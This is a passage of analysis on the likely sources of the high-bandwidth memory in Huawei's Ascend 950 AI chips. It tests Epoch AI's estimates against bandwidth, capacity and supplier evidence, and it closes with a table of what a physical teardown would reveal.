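Epoch AI gives two reasons why the stockpiled 16 GB stacks of HBM2E cannot go into the 950DT. The chip has four places for memory, so the 96 GB version needs 24 GB in each, and HBM2E is too slow to provide the chip's 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

The capacity argument depends on the package having four places for memory stacks. Xu's speech did not give a number. With six places, 96 GB would be exactly six of the old 16 GB stacks. The speed argument holds either way. SK Hynix's HBM2E reaches 460 GB/s at most, so even eight stacks would fall short of 4 TB/s. Nine stacks would give exactly 144 GB and slightly more than 4 TB/s, but the 96 GB version would then have six stacks and only 2.8 TB/s, and Huawei lists 4 TB/s for both. Unless Huawei's specifications are wrong, the 950DT does not use HBM2E.

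That rules out most, but perhaps not all, of the stockpile. Epoch AI says the stored Samsung memory was "largely" HBM2E. If 5% of the 13 million stacks were a newer generation, those 650,000 stacks would be enough for about 160,000 950DTs, before packaging losses. No one has publicly reported that Chinese companies bought that many newer stacks, but Korean memory in a 950DT would not by itself prove smuggling after the controls.

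The speed also raises a problem for Epoch AI's own account, which assigns the 240,000 950DTs to Chinese memory of "HBM3-class" or better. The HBM3 standard stops at about 819 GB/s per stack, so four standard stacks would supply about 3.3 TB/s, less than the chip's 4 TB/s. Either the chip has more than four stacks, or HiZQ has a wider interface than the standard, or the chip needs HBM3E, which is harder for a Chinese maker to produce.

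### Who could have made it

CXMT is the obvious candidate for the 950PR because it has plenty of ordinary memory. Its position in HBM is less clear. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's HBM production will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, so much of the 2026 growth would only reach Huawei's customers in 2027. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM.

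CXMT's disclosures do not confirm any of this. The company went public in Shanghai on 27 July 2026, and *3万亿长鑫，“第四把椅子”能坐多久？* (袁振商业笔记, 2026) pointed out that it had disclosed nothing clear about mass production or validation of HBM3. A company selling shares would normally want to advertise such a success, although a Huawei supplier may prefer not to attract US regulators' attention. If no Chinese company had HBM in volume when Huawei began assembling 950DTs, as Downing's November report suggests, the first ones must contain either foreign memory or Chinese memory from small early batches.

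A post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a discussion on Sino Defence Forum, makes a more optimistic claim. It puts CXMT's HBM3 yield at around 50% and adds that another DRAM maker, Fujian Jinhua, is preparing a "custom HBM3" for the 950 with Huawei. A forum post is poor evidence, and even if this one is right, Fujian Jinhua's memory is still some way from shipping.

The case that XMC supplies HBM to Huawei rests mostly on assumption. Epoch AI's model assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei. At equal yields, that would be about 12% of Huawei's Chinese-made HBM, enough for roughly 28,000 950DTs in 2026.

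SwaySure, a state-controlled memory maker in Shenzhen, would fit the word "proprietary" best. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reports a claim by the site Blocks & Files, based on media reports and analysts' posts, that Huawei may be building and running DRAM factories in a joint venture with SwaySure. Huawei denies it. The claim fits Patel and colleagues' view that Huawei wants to own the manufacturing of its memory as well as its logic. But a DRAM factory is only the first step towards HBM, and Epoch AI expects SwaySure to have meaningful HBM capacity only later in the decade. SwaySure is therefore a more likely supplier for later Ascends than for the 950.

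Smuggled Korean memory would solve the speed problem, because Samsung and SK Hynix both make HBM3E that runs at more than 1 TB/s per stack. Smugglers' prices do not rule it out either. At the $4,000 per 24 GB stack that Stan reports, the memory for a 96 GB 950DT would cost $16,000, or about 43% of the roughly $37,000 that Huawei was quoting for the chip in September 2026. The remaining $21,000 or so could cover the logic dies and packaging. Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 such 950DTs in 2026 is only a scenario. Huawei reportedly asked customers to find their own memory for the later 960DT, which at least suggests that Chinese supply was still short.

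A finished Korean memory stack already contains its maker's base die, so if Huawei used such stacks in the 950DT, "HiZQ 2.0" would be little more than Huawei's name for Korean memory.

### Huawei's own memory research

Huawei does design memory. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) describes a custom HBM that Huawei is due to present on 16 February 2027 at ISSCC, the main conference for chip circuits. The memory has five layers, a built-in memory controller and 4,096 data connections, twice as many as standard HBM4. Huawei joins whole wafers by hybrid bonding, which connects copper to copper without solder.

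王 says it is unclear whether this design is connected to the memory in the Ascend 950. The design's capacity suggests that it is not HiZQ 2.0, because five layers of 100 mm² each, at the density of CXMT's memory, would hold about 19 GB, less than the 24 GB or 36 GB per stack that a four-stack 950DT needs. Its speed would be a closer match. With 4,096 connections, a stack could supply 1 TB/s at only 2 gigabits per second per connection, which is slower than HBM2E runs. A wide interface like this would let Huawei reach the 950DT's bandwidth with fairly slow Chinese DRAM.

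The research does not prove that the HBM design is being manufactured, either. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) notes that the Bloomberg report on the design did not establish how close the design is to commercial production. The paper's author list may be more useful than its circuits for identifying a manufacturer, since chip papers usually give every author's employer. A co-author from CXMT or XMC would point to a manufacturing partner. XMC would be a natural choice because it belongs to the same group as the flash maker YMTC, which according to Epoch AI already uses hybrid bonding in its products.

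### What to look for inside a 950

Most of these questions would be easy to settle with the chip on a laboratory bench.

| Finding | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Memory modules away from the logic dies, with no interposer under them | Not standard HBM, probably LPDDR or something similar |
| Vertical copper connections through the DRAM dies and a base die underneath | Stacked memory of the HBM type |
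| DRAM dies with Samsung or SK Hynix markings | Foreign memory, with the date needed to tell old stock from smuggling |
| DRAM dies with CXMT's markings, density and cell structure | CXMT |
| DRAM dies that match no known maker | A new manufacturer such as SwaySure, or a new design from an existing one |
| Base die with a HiSilicon marking | Huawei designed part of the memory, whoever made the DRAM |
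| Copper-to-copper joints without solder | A link with Huawei's conference design |

A CT scan could settle the first two points without damaging the chip. The scan alone would show whether Epoch AI or Shan and Patel are right about the 950PR. Identifying the maker requires comparing the memory dies with known ones. For CXMT, a laboratory could use the company's phone memory, since a manufacturer tends to use similar memory cells in several products. For SwaySure or XMC, the laboratory may have no known dies to compare, and could then only rule out the other makers.

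Reading the electronic ID found in standard HBM stacks might show more quickly where the 950DT's memory comes from, but a proprietary memory may not have one. Shan and Patel had access to a working 950PR, but possibly only remotely, so SemiAnalysis may not have one that its laboratory could open.

Opening one chip of each version would not be enough to show where the memory comes from. Shan and Patel say that many of Huawei's memory stacks miss the target speed or have defects, so Huawei sorts them into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. Different grades might come from different suppliers. A new Chinese production line would probably make stacks of poor and uneven quality, but stacks salvaged from other packages could vary just as much. A 144 GB 950DT is the version most worth opening, because with four stacks it would need 36 GB in each, a size that Korean makers already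 sell as HBM3E and that no Chinese company is known to produce.
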